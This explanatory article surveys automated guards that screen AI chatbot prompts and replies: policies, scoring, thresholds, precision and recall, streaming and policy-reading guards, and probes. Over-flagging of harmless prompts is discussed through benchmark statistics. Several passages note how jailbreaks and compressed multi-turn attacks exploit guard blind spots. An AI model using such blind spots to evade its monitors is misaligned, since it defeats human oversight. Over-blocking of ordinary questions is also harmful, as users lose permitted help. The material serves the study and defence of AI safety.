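# Screening AI-generated text for unsafe or manipulative content, and deciding whether to continue, warn or block

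## What a text guard is and what it decides

A text guard is an automated system that checks whether any message between a person and an AI model breaks a policy, a set of written rules about which content counts as a violation. The guard is separate from the model that writes the replies. Many guards today are themselves language models, trained only for this job and often much smaller than the model they check. Companies that offer chatbots use guards to catch content such as instructions for making weapons, encouragement of suicide and hate speech. In principle, guards could also catch manipulation, which is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. Engineers also use the terms guardrail, safeguard, moderation model and safety classifier, which mean nearly the same thing.

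Someone has to decide in advance whether to show a flagged text, show it with a warning, or block it, because the guard's verdict has no effect by itself.

### Where the guard sits

In the simplest case, a person types a request and a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write more of it) writes a reply. A guard can judge the request, which is called prompt screening, and the reply, which is called response screening. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) defines response screening as asking whether the response is unsafe given the prompt. The prompt matters because "yes, about two hours" could be an answer about roasting a chicken or about how long a poison takes to work.

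A guard's judgements of the prompt and the reply can differ. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a model that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question breaks no rule, but the reply falls under criminal planning. The opposite case, in which the user asks for something dangerous and the model declines, should be more common. Here a guard should flag the prompt and pass the reply. However, OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

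How much to rely on each check depends partly on attitude to risk. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contrasts a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline prompts through on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, with a "prevent-at-source" approach, which stops them before the model sees them. The team found less agreement between public test sets on prompts than on responses, and suspects that this difference in attitude is the reason. Stopping a prompt early denies some users a harmless reply, while letting it through leaves safety to the model and the check on its response.

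A person can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) therefore defines a guard as a classifier that gives a whole conversation one label, safe or unsafe. This takes a lot of computation, because the guard has to process every token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation before it can label it, and the full conversations in Kim's main test averaged over 3,000 tokens.

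AI agents act through tools such as a search engine or an email account, which adds two more points where text can be screened. Microsoft lets developers screen the user's input, the call the agent proposes to send to a tool, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool checks run only if the settings in force include them. An agent inherits the settings of its underlying model unless the developer assigns it others, which then replace the model's settings completely. An agent assigned violence detection only at the input and output will therefore exchange unscanned text with its tools, even if the model's settings include tool checks.

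### Policy, detector and action

A filter's decision to block a text depends on a policy, a detector and a rule. The policy defines what kinds of text are violations, the detector estimates how likely the text is to be one, and the rule turns that estimate into an action.

People choose the policy, and their choices are often debatable. Inan and colleagues split it into a taxonomy, which lists the kinds of risk, and guidelines, which draw the line within each kind. Under their self-harm guideline, even an entirely supportive reply to someone who expresses an intent to self-harm is inappropriate unless it links to health resources. A counsellor might write a different rule, and a detector could apply either. Context makes it harder to draw the line. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) label "I will kill you" as violence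 under OpenAI's taxonomy, but concede that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

A guard can miss harmful text because its policy has no category for it. OpenAI's current moderation service covers thirteen categories, all of them forms of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content or violence. Llama Guard's original taxonomy had six. Neither has a category for manipulation. Qwen3Guard's policy comes closest, with a catch-all for "unethical acts" and an entry for false political information. A courteous, well-written message that plays on a reader's loneliness to sell them something may pass all three guards even if each applies its policy correctly.

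The detector usually returns a score, a number that rises with the estimated likelihood of a violation. Some detectors return a label instead, or return both. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The last label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. Developers can choose to count controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

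The system then shows the text unchanged (continue), shows it with a notice (warn) or withholds it (block). The threshold is the score at which the system switches from one action to another, and where to set it depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The system can also use fallback, in which a less capable model answers in place of the one whose reply was blocked, or human review, in which a person makes or checks the decision.

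Anthropic already uses fallback routinely. It runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which knows less biology and is therefore less useful to a malicious user. Some requests get no fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

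Suppliers of guards tend to separate detecting a problem from acting on it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes a policy and a text and returns a conclusion, which developers may use or ignore as they choose. OpenAI's moderation documentation advises treating scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision". Microsoft offers two actions, "annotate" and "annotate and block". The first attaches the finding and lets the application decide what to do, which could include showing a warning. For agents, Microsoft supports only "annotate and block", so a developer who wants an agent to warn has to build that separately.

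Separating the policy, the detector and the choice of action makes it easier to find the cause of a mistake. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous and gets no answer. The policy may forbid all talk of overdoses, in which case the detector worked correctly and someone should rewrite the rule. The policy may instead allow medical questions, and the detector may have misread this one. Or the detector may have reasonably given a middling score, but the operator had set the system to block at that score when a warning would have been enough. Retraining the detector would help only in the second case.

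### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A guard's verdict on a text has four possible outcomes when measured against a policy. Suppose a guard screens 100 texts, 10 of which violate the policy, and flags 17.

| | Guard flags the text | Guard does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Violating text (10) | Correct flag: 8 | Miss: 2 |
| Harmless text (90) | False alarm: 9 | Correct pass: 81 |

A false alarm becomes a false block if the system then withholds the text. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a likely miss, a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misrepresentation, but a general-purpose guard may well not flag it.

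Five numbers summarise such a table:

- The base rate is the share of all texts that are violations: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of violating texts that the guard flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, twice their product divided by their sum: here 0.59. It is high only if both are high.

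The list omits accuracy because a guard can score well on it without catching any violations. This guard is right about 89 texts in 100, while a guard that never flagged anything would be right about 90. Accuracy becomes more misleading as violations get rarer, and in real use they can be very rare. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. A guard that ignored self-harm altogether would have been 99.96% accurate at detecting it on that sample. The team had the same problem when it audited its human labellers. Their agreement with the auditors could look excellent because nearly everything was harmless, so the team switched to F1 on samples rich in likely violations.

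Precision falls even further when the targeted content is rare. If the imaginary guard still has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, but screens 100,000 prompts of which 40 concern self-harm, it catches 32 of them and raises 9,996 false alarms. Roughly one flag in 300 is then correct. Because precision depends so heavily on the mix of prompts, an operator learns very little from a precision figure without the base rate.

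A weakness of F1 is that it depends on whose policy produced the "right" answers. On the prompts of a public test set called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set the order reverses, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose. The detector is the same in all four runs. The modes differ only in how they treat controversial texts, and the makers of Aegis drew a stricter line than OpenAI did. A high F1 is therefore evidence both of a good detector and of a policy that happens to match the test, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

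### From comment filters to guards

The first widely used detectors of this kind screened what people wrote to each other. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had crowd workers label over 100,000 English Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, then built a classifier that performed about as well as three of those workers combined. The work was part of a collaboration between the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that led to Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 that scored comments for "toxicity". *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It scored each text without information about the speaker or what had come before, and it ignored everything after the first 501 characters. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December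 2026 as the service's last day.

In August 2022, Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced a classifier in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that was free for developers building on OpenAI's models. It covered sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues introduced Llama Guard. They argued that existing tools, including OpenAI's, made poor guards because they did not distinguish a user's words from a model's and enforced one fixed policy. They trained a language model of modest size on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and tested it on the rest. The guard's input included the policy, and a few words of its instructions changed depending on whether it was judging the user or the model. As far as they knew, they were the first to treat these as separate tasks.

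Later guards cover more languages and more kinds of text. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, and the Qwen team also trained it on reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before they answer. One version judges a reply token by token as the model produces it, so it can interrupt a dangerous answer halfway, but repeated checks also create more chances for error. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares guards of this type and counts a reply as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point, so a long harmless reply offers many chances for a false alarm. Other services, such as OpenAI's moderation, return scores for a streamed reply only once it is complete, by which time an application that displays words as they arrive has shown all of them.

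### Why a model that refuses still gets a guard

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a second system is useful because that training sometimes fails. Lek and colleagues point to jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get a model past its refusals, and to the many unusual requests that nobody anticipated in training. OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth" because it trains the model to respond safely, then adds further layers for when it doesn't.

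An experiment by the Qwen team gives a rough idea of how many unsafe replies remain after safety training. The team trained a small model to answer more safely, using verdicts from Qwen3Guard as part of the reward, and tested it on 2,210 prompts, 2,000 of them harmful. With its reasoning mode off, the model's rate of safe replies rose from 64.7% to 98.1% according to one automated judge, and from 47.5% to 86.5% according to another. About 2% to 14% of the replies were therefore still unsafe, depending on the judge. Larger models with more thorough training may do better, but even a much smaller share of unsafe replies would matter for a service with millions of users.

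A separate guard also has practical advantages that would remain even if refusals were more reliable. Choi and colleagues note that safety training is expensive and that an external guard can enforce a policy without any change to the model. One model may serve a children's tutor and a crime novelist, whose publishers want different rules. OpenAI reports that its internal guard, which reads its policy each time it runs, lets the company revise rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a new model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. In some recent launches, such checking took up to 16% of all the computing power used.

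A guard adds less protection when it fails on the same texts as the model. If a model gave unsafe replies to 2% of harmful requests and a guard missed 20% of unsafe replies, only 0.4% of the requests would end in an unsafe reply that the guard missed. This assumes that the model's unsafe replies are no harder to catch than others, and an attacker will look for ones that are harder. Kim cites an earlier study by Ha and colleagues (2025) in which compressing a many-turn attack into a single structured message often made it more successful, because the compressed form exploited blind spots in both the models' own refusals and external guards.

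## How guards trained on labelled examples reach a verdict

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Developers turn one into a guard by training it on labelled examples until the token it predicts is a verdict.

### From a text to a score

Llama Guard set the pattern that many later guards follow. Inan and colleagues place the text inside a template with four parts:

1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the model's.
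2. The policy, as a numbered list of categories, each with a plain description of what the rules allow and forbid.
3. The conversation.
4. The output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the violated categories.

The guard processes the completed template and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After training, nearly all of the probability should fall on "safe" and "unsafe", each of which is a single token for Llama Guard. Suppose "unsafe" gets 0.70, "safe" gets 0.28 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.02. The guard writes "unsafe", and its score is 0.70, or 0.71 if the operator counts only the two verdict words. The score alone does not show whether the guard is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of texts with that score are violations.

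A guard's score can be much more useful than its verdict. ShieldGemma is a family of guards that Google trained on synthetic examples, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, usually used to measure its size). Lek and colleagues measured how well guards rank violating texts above harmless ones, regardless of threshold, and separately measured F1 at a threshold of 0.5. On the replies in a test set called SafeRLHF, the smallest ShieldGemma scored 91 out of 100 for ranking but had an F1 of only 26, because it ranked the violating replies near the top but scored most of them below 0.5. An operator who looked only at its verdicts would think it nearly useless, when much of the problem was the threshold. More parameters did not fix this, as the 27-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 36 across six test sets, compared with 75 for the 9-billion one.

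Because Llama Guard's policy is part of its input, an operator can list a single category and get a score for that category alone. This works only if the guard applies the categories in its input rather than those it was trained on. Inan and colleagues therefore deleted categories that the text did not violate from some training examples, and kept the label. In other examples, they deleted every violated category and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard could not learn that category 3, say, always means criminal planning.

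### A classification head in place of a word

An older and cheaper design uses an encoder, a language model that processes a whole text in both directions and turns it into a list of numbers instead of writing more text. A classification head, a small extra layer, then converts those numbers into scores. For a category *c*, the simplest head computes

score(*c*) = σ(*w*<sub>c</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>c</sub>),

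where *h* is the encoder's list of numbers, *w*<sub>c</sub> and *b*<sub>c</sub> are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the operator wants one score for the whole text, the highest category score will do.

An encoder gives all its scores in one pass and writes nothing. *GLiGuard* (2026) argues that writing a verdict token by token is a wasteful way to do what is really classification. Its encoder judges the prompt, the reply, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies at once, and its makers describe it as competitive with guards 23 to 90 times larger. The time saved can matter. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured how long models of typical guard sizes take to write a 14-token verdict on a current Nvidia chip. A model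 with 1.7 billion parameters took 27 milliseconds and one with 4 billion took 39, and a guard that checks a long reply several times pays that cost each time. (A system that needs only Llama Guard's score can stop after the first token.)

A typical encoder has a fixed set of categories, so adding one means collecting labelled examples and retraining. GLiGuard partly avoids this by taking a list of tasks as input. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) introduces a different family of encoders and places it in a "middle tier" between narrow classifiers and large language-model guards. Until recently, there was little evidence for choosing between the designs. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found no earlier work that systematically compared modern encoders with language-model judges on adversarial text.

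### What the examples teach

Llama Guard was trained on a small set of labelled examples. Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some compliant and some refusing. Their in-house red team, who normally attack AI systems to find weaknesses, then labelled the prompts and replies. The full set had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, and a quarter of those would have gone to testing. Most of the guard's ability to recognise self-harm must therefore come from the general training of the underlying model.

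Choi and colleagues count 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-reply pairs in the training data of WildGuard (2024), a guard with 7 billion parameters. Unlike Llama Guard, WildGuard also labels whether the reply is a refusal. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) explain in *HaloGuard 2.0* that this helps because a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same prompt but need opposite labels.

Qwen3Guard's training set is far larger, at 1.19 million samples, 41% of them prompts and 59% replies. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, some came from people and some from models. The team broke its policy into finer topics, collected a few seed prompts for each, and had language models write more. To vary the wording, it told the models to include particular keywords, such as "TNT" or "black powder" for explosives. Models with safety training rarely write anything unsafe, so the team got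 unsafe replies from a base model, which has not yet had that training. The team then translated material into 15 more languages.

Several Qwen models labelled the data by vote. On a small set that people had also labelled, the voted labels reached an F1 above 0.9. This is good agreement, but many of the 1.19 million labels could still be wrong, and a guard learns from those too. The team later used a larger model to correct labels, which raised average F1 by about 0.5 to 1 point.

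The team also wrote pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat an innocent word as a sign of danger. This pair teaches the guard that "make" is harmless, but a guard could still classify both prompts correctly by reacting to "bomb". To learn to tell a bomb-maker from a historian, it needs harmful and harmless examples on the same dangerous topic. Lenin and colleagues designed their training set to include these. In its first part, 38% of the replies come from a pool of harmless text about dangerous subjects, such as clinical or historical explanations, which uses the same vocabulary as the harmful replies.

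### A label for borderline texts

The people and models that supplied Qwen3Guard's data produced few examples of "controversial" text, so the Qwen team had to find more. It used the fact that how readily a guard labels text unsafe depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training. For an ideal classifier, doubling the number of safe examples halves the odds of "unsafe" for every text. A text with a 50% probability of being unsafe drops to 33% and its label flips, while a text at 95% drops only to 90% and stays unsafe. Changing the mix therefore changes the verdict only on texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

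The team split its training data into halves. It trained a strict model and a permissive one on the first half, using a different ratio of safe to unsafe examples for each. Both models then classified the texts in the second half, and any text they disagreed on was labelled "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, so that no model labelled texts it had trained on.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself about which ratio produced which model. It first says that doubling the safe examples made a model more permissive, as the calculation above would predict. It then describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples, and the permissive model as the one trained with extra unsafe examples. The most likely explanation is that the second statement swaps the two names. The controversial labels would be the same either way, since they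 depend only on whether the two models disagree, but anyone who rebuilds the method should check which model is which.

A more serious problem is that "controversial" suggests a text about which reasonable people disagree, while the procedure finds texts that two versions of a model classify differently. That can also happen because the text is hard for the model to interpret. Results on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers adapted into many languages, suggest that both causes are present. For the largest Qwen3Guard, F1 on the English prompts falls from 92.1 to 74.8 when controversial texts count as safe. Averaged over 30 languages outside the ten most prominent in the test, it falls from 83.9 to 43.9. The prompts are unlikely to be that much more debatable in those languages. The guard's classifications are probably less certain there, and it gives the uncertain cases the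 middle label.

### Strict mode, loose mode and rival policies

Qwen3Guard does better on Aegis in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, but better on OpenAI's moderation set in loose mode, which counts them as safe. This is because the two datasets follow different policies. For comparison, the Qwen team also trained a version of its 4-billion-parameter guard without the "controversial" label. The figures below are F1 scores on prompts.

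| Test set | No middle label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |

On the first three sets, the guard limited to the labels safe and unsafe falls between the two modes. Its single compromise policy is too strict for ToxicChat and OpenAI and too lenient for Aegis, and more training on that policy would not make it the best on all three. WildGuard has the same problem, scoring 89.4 on Aegis but 72.1 on OpenAI's set, where it flags too much.

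This makes average scores hard to interpret. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for its largest Qwen3Guard model on seven English prompt sets, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, and 85.8 for WildGuard. But the 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each set. Using one mode throughout gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both below PolyGuard. The comparison favours Qwen3Guard because the other guards had only one setting each, although an operator could get the benefit of the better mode by testing both on its own labelled texts. Qwen3Guard's lead on replies does not depend on picking modes, since strict mode throughout averages 83.6, close to the reported 83.9 and well above WildGuard's 79.9.

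### Screening during generation

A system can screen a reply before it is complete by running an ordinary guard repeatedly as the reply grows, but each check starts again from the first word. For a reply of 1,024 tokens checked every 32 tokens, the guard would process 16,896 tokens in total.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard processes each token once. It keeps the language model but replaces the written verdict with classification heads, which turn the model's internal state into probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, and for each category of harm. One head classifies the prompt at its last token, and another classifies the reply at every token.

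Training such a guard requires knowing where in each reply the harm begins, and the existing labels covered only whole replies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team estimated the starting point:

1. Cut the reply off after a given token and have several language models write possible endings.
2. Have the ordinary Qwen3Guard judge each completed version. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
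3. Ask a much larger model whether the text up to that token is already unsafe, ignoring what might follow. This step is needed because models may write harmful endings to harmless beginnings.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the start of the harm, and give it and everything after it the label of the whole reply.

In use, the guard flags a reply only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, a 500-token reply would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.05% chance of two in a row. Real verdicts on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the rule helps less than these figures suggest, but it still stops an isolated false flag on one token from flagging the whole reply.

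In the Qwen team's tests, faster detection came with a modest drop in the largest guard's average F1 on English replies, from 83.9 to 81.1. In 86% of 813 unsafe replies, the first flagged token was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm. Harm was harder to detect in replies that included the model's reasoning, where the guard detected it within the first 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

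Other researchers doubt that these guards follow the reply. *NExT-Guard* compares where guards stop on 300 replies in which annotators had marked the unsafe words. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard tended to stop before the first marked word. The paper, which proposes a competing method, attributes this to overreaction to single keywords. Both results can be true, because a guard can stop before the first unsafe word and still be in the right sentence.

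Lenin and colleagues found another possible cause in their own training data. Of 144,721 unsafe replies, 98% were harmful from the first token, so a guard can do well on such data from the prompt alone. When the team gave its guard pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, the guard labelled both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. The team then trained it further on 106,043 new replies, in which about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. Averaging the weights of the old and new models raised F1 on six English test sets from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms by 38%. The experiment does not show that Qwen3Guard has the same fault, but its training data may well have been similar.

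HaloGuard also changes the stopping rule to stop when two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70 or when a single token scores at least 0.975. The single-token condition covers one-token replies, which a two-token rule can never flag. Even "Yes" can be harmful, depending on the question.

Whatever its stopping rule, a guard cannot judge words that the model has not yet written. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this is why guards often block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss harm in jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for the end of each sentence, so the guard judges complete thoughts and runs fewer checks. The system shows each sentence only after it passes, so readers wait slightly longer. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still checks every token and shows it only after it passes. During training, it uses labels for whole replies to estimate where harm begins.

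### Asking which label better explains the text

All the guards above start with a text and predict a label. In September 2026 Lek and colleagues introduced LLaDA-Guard, which reverses the question. It assumes first that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe, and asks under which assumption the text itself is more probable. The score is

*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe).

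A positive score means that the text is more likely under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, σ(*s*) is the probability that the text is unsafe, so a score of 2 means an 88% chance. When LLaDA-Guard scores a reply, it uses the prompt as context but does not score the prompt itself.

The guard estimates these probabilities with a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides about 15% of the tokens, gives the model the label "unsafe" for the text, and measures how much probability the model assigns to the original tokens. It repeats this with the label "safe" and averages over three random choices of hidden tokens per label, so one verdict takes six passes over the text.

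One argument for the method is that training a guard to predict labels rewards shortcuts. A guard trained on many harmful prompts containing "credit card details" can learn to flag the phrase and ignore the rest, because its training doesn't require it to account for the other words. Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to several guards a little at a time and found that the conventional ones often jumped from low scores to near certainty when a suspicious phrase appeared. LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually. There is also a theoretical argument from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result which implies that, for any given false-positive rate, no test has higher recall than one that compares the two true probabilities. The guard has only estimates of those probabilities, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

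LLaDA-Guard's advantage in practice is mixed. Its F1 averaged 84.9 over six test sets, against 84.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better. The 0.1-point lead over WildGuard is too small to mean anything. The 2.1-point lead over Qwen3Guard depends on the choice of mode, because the Qwen3Guard scores used for ToxicChat and OpenAI's set match its strict mode. In loose mode, the Qwen team measured 82.8 and 81.3 on those two sets, above LLaDA-Guard's 77.6 and 75.1.

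The evidence on shortcuts is better. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". LLaDA-Guard judged 88% of them safe, compared with 80% for Qwen3Guard and 77% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 reached 95% but was weaker at catching violations. Another test measured how often the prompt improperly changed a guard's verdict on a reply. This happened in 6% of cases for LLaDA-Guard and roughly 30% for WildGuard. Guards with separate templates for prompts and replies also largely avoided the problem, so generative scoring is not the only way to prevent it.

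### How the guards of late 2026 compare

The newest guards are smaller and raise fewer false alarms, but their F1 has improved less. HaloGuard 2.0, released in November 2026, has 0.8 billion parameters. By Lenin and colleagues' figures, it has an F1 of 83.6 on English replies, level with the best guards that wait for the whole reply. That is 2.6 points above the best streaming Qwen3Guard, which has five times as many parameters. The team used the same test sets to help choose HaloGuard's stopping rule, but the score was still 83.3 on the halves it held back. A multilingual version scores 83.1 across 17 languages, against 78.1 for its closest rival. The team trained this version on the test's companion dataset, which may explain part of its lead.

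*PGuard* (2026), from an Alibaba team, compares several guards on eight sets of replies. YuFeng-XGuard, also from Alibaba and described in *TRACE* (2026) as "reasoning-centric", has the highest average F1 at 0.881, followed by Qwen3Guard at 0.866. The whole difference comes from one test set, S-Eval, on which YuFeng-XGuard scores 0.910 and Qwen3Guard 0.785. Without S-Eval, YuFeng-XGuard averages 0.876 and Qwen3Guard 0.877.

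Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran the broadest of these comparisons, using 72,229 texts from 21 public test sets in six languages. They design chips for running small models and trained two of the guards themselves, so they have a stake in the result. For guards with both a strict and a loose mode, the F1 columns use whichever mode scored better on each test set. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts each guard flagged, on PHTest and on the thousand hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a similar collection.

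| Guard | Parameters | F1, English prompts | F1, English replies | PHTest flagged | OR-Bench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (new) | 1.7 billion | 88.0 | 82.6 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (new) | 4 billion | 88.9 | 83.5 | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 89.9 | 83.7 | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 billion | 86.3 | 80.8 | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.8 | 68.1 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

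The larger new guard and Qwen3Guard are within a point of each other on F1, but Qwen3Guard flags more than eleven times as many harmless prompts on OR-Bench. An operator choosing by F1 alone would pick Qwen3Guard and might block a large share of innocent questions about dangerous subjects. The real gap in false alarms may be smaller, because the table may combine F1 scores from Qwen3Guard's better mode with false alarms from its stricter one. Lek and colleagues found the same 23.8% on PHTest as in the table for this Qwen3Guard model, apparently in strict mode.

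## Guards that read a written policy, use the model's internal activity, or work in stages

A guard trained on labelled examples usually needs new examples and more training when the policy changes. Guards that reason from a written policy reduce this need. Each check by a trained guard also means running a second model over text that the writing model has already processed, and probes on the writing model's internal activity reduce this extra computation. A cascade first runs a guard that needs little compute, then passes only a small share of texts to one that needs more.

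### Reasoning from a written policy

Llama Guard's input includes a list of categories, but it learned to apply them from examples and writes its verdict immediately. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes of about 20 and 120 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning first and works with whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI had developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained a model to label texts under a policy by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

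OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing the policy in four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short borderline examples. The guard can return a 0 or 1, the label of the broken rule, or a fuller record that includes a brief reason, for example that a post compares a protected group to animals. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

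A guard that reads a written policy is most useful when the policy changes. Suppose a gaming forum wants to find posts about cheating. Its staff would need thousands of labelled posts to train a classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they can instead write a page of rules and add a sentence when a new way to cheat appears. They can also run the old and new rules on the same posts and compare the flags before the change affects users.

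The rules still need careful drafting. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In early tests the best policies were 400 to 600 tokens long, although the guard gave reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. A developer can include several policies at once, but this reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

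OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) measured how often models gave a text the right label under every policy in the input. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, and 32.5% for the model gpt-oss-safeguard was built from. Safety Reasoner reached 52.2%. The scores look low partly because one wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score 47%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

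On public test sets, guards that read a written policy have no clear advantage over guards trained on examples. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat and 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, about a fifth the size, does about as well in loose mode. OpenAI itself says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Reading the policy is therefore worthwhile mainly when the rules are new, change often or have few labelled examples.

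The guard needs considerable time and computation because it has to generate its reasoning before its verdict. At the speed that Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured for a 4-billion-parameter model, 300 tokens of reasoning would take roughly 0.8 seconds. To reduce this load, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner only on texts that small classifiers select. In some cases it also shows the text immediately and finishes the review afterwards, which avoids a delay but means that people may see harmful text before the system removes it.

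### Checking that the guard follows the policy

A guard can receive a written policy and still classify text by what it learned in training. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting only the rule that a text breaks, which should change the verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, made this change in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, made it in only 36%. DynaGuard had the highest F1 of the three with the full policy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, but an operator could run the same check on any guard that takes a written policy.

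OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. A moderator who gets a flag citing a particular rule should therefore check the rule before relying on the citation.

Policy-reading guards can be much smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes three guards that judge records of what an AI agent did, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each writes an analysis and then lists any rules the agent broke. The policy is placed in the guard's trusted instructions and the agent's record in an area marked as untrusted, which should make the guard less likely to follow instructions inside the text it is judging. The 4-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark and 71.8% on another, so its accuracy depends heavily on the policies and cases in the test.

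### Linear probes

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and the system normally then discards them. A linear probe turns them into a probability of harm:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>), where *z*<sub>t</sub> = *w* · *a*<sub>t</sub> + *b*.

Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*. The probe computes the same weighted sum and sigmoid as an encoder's classification head, but the activations come from the model that writes the reply. Training the probe does not change that model.

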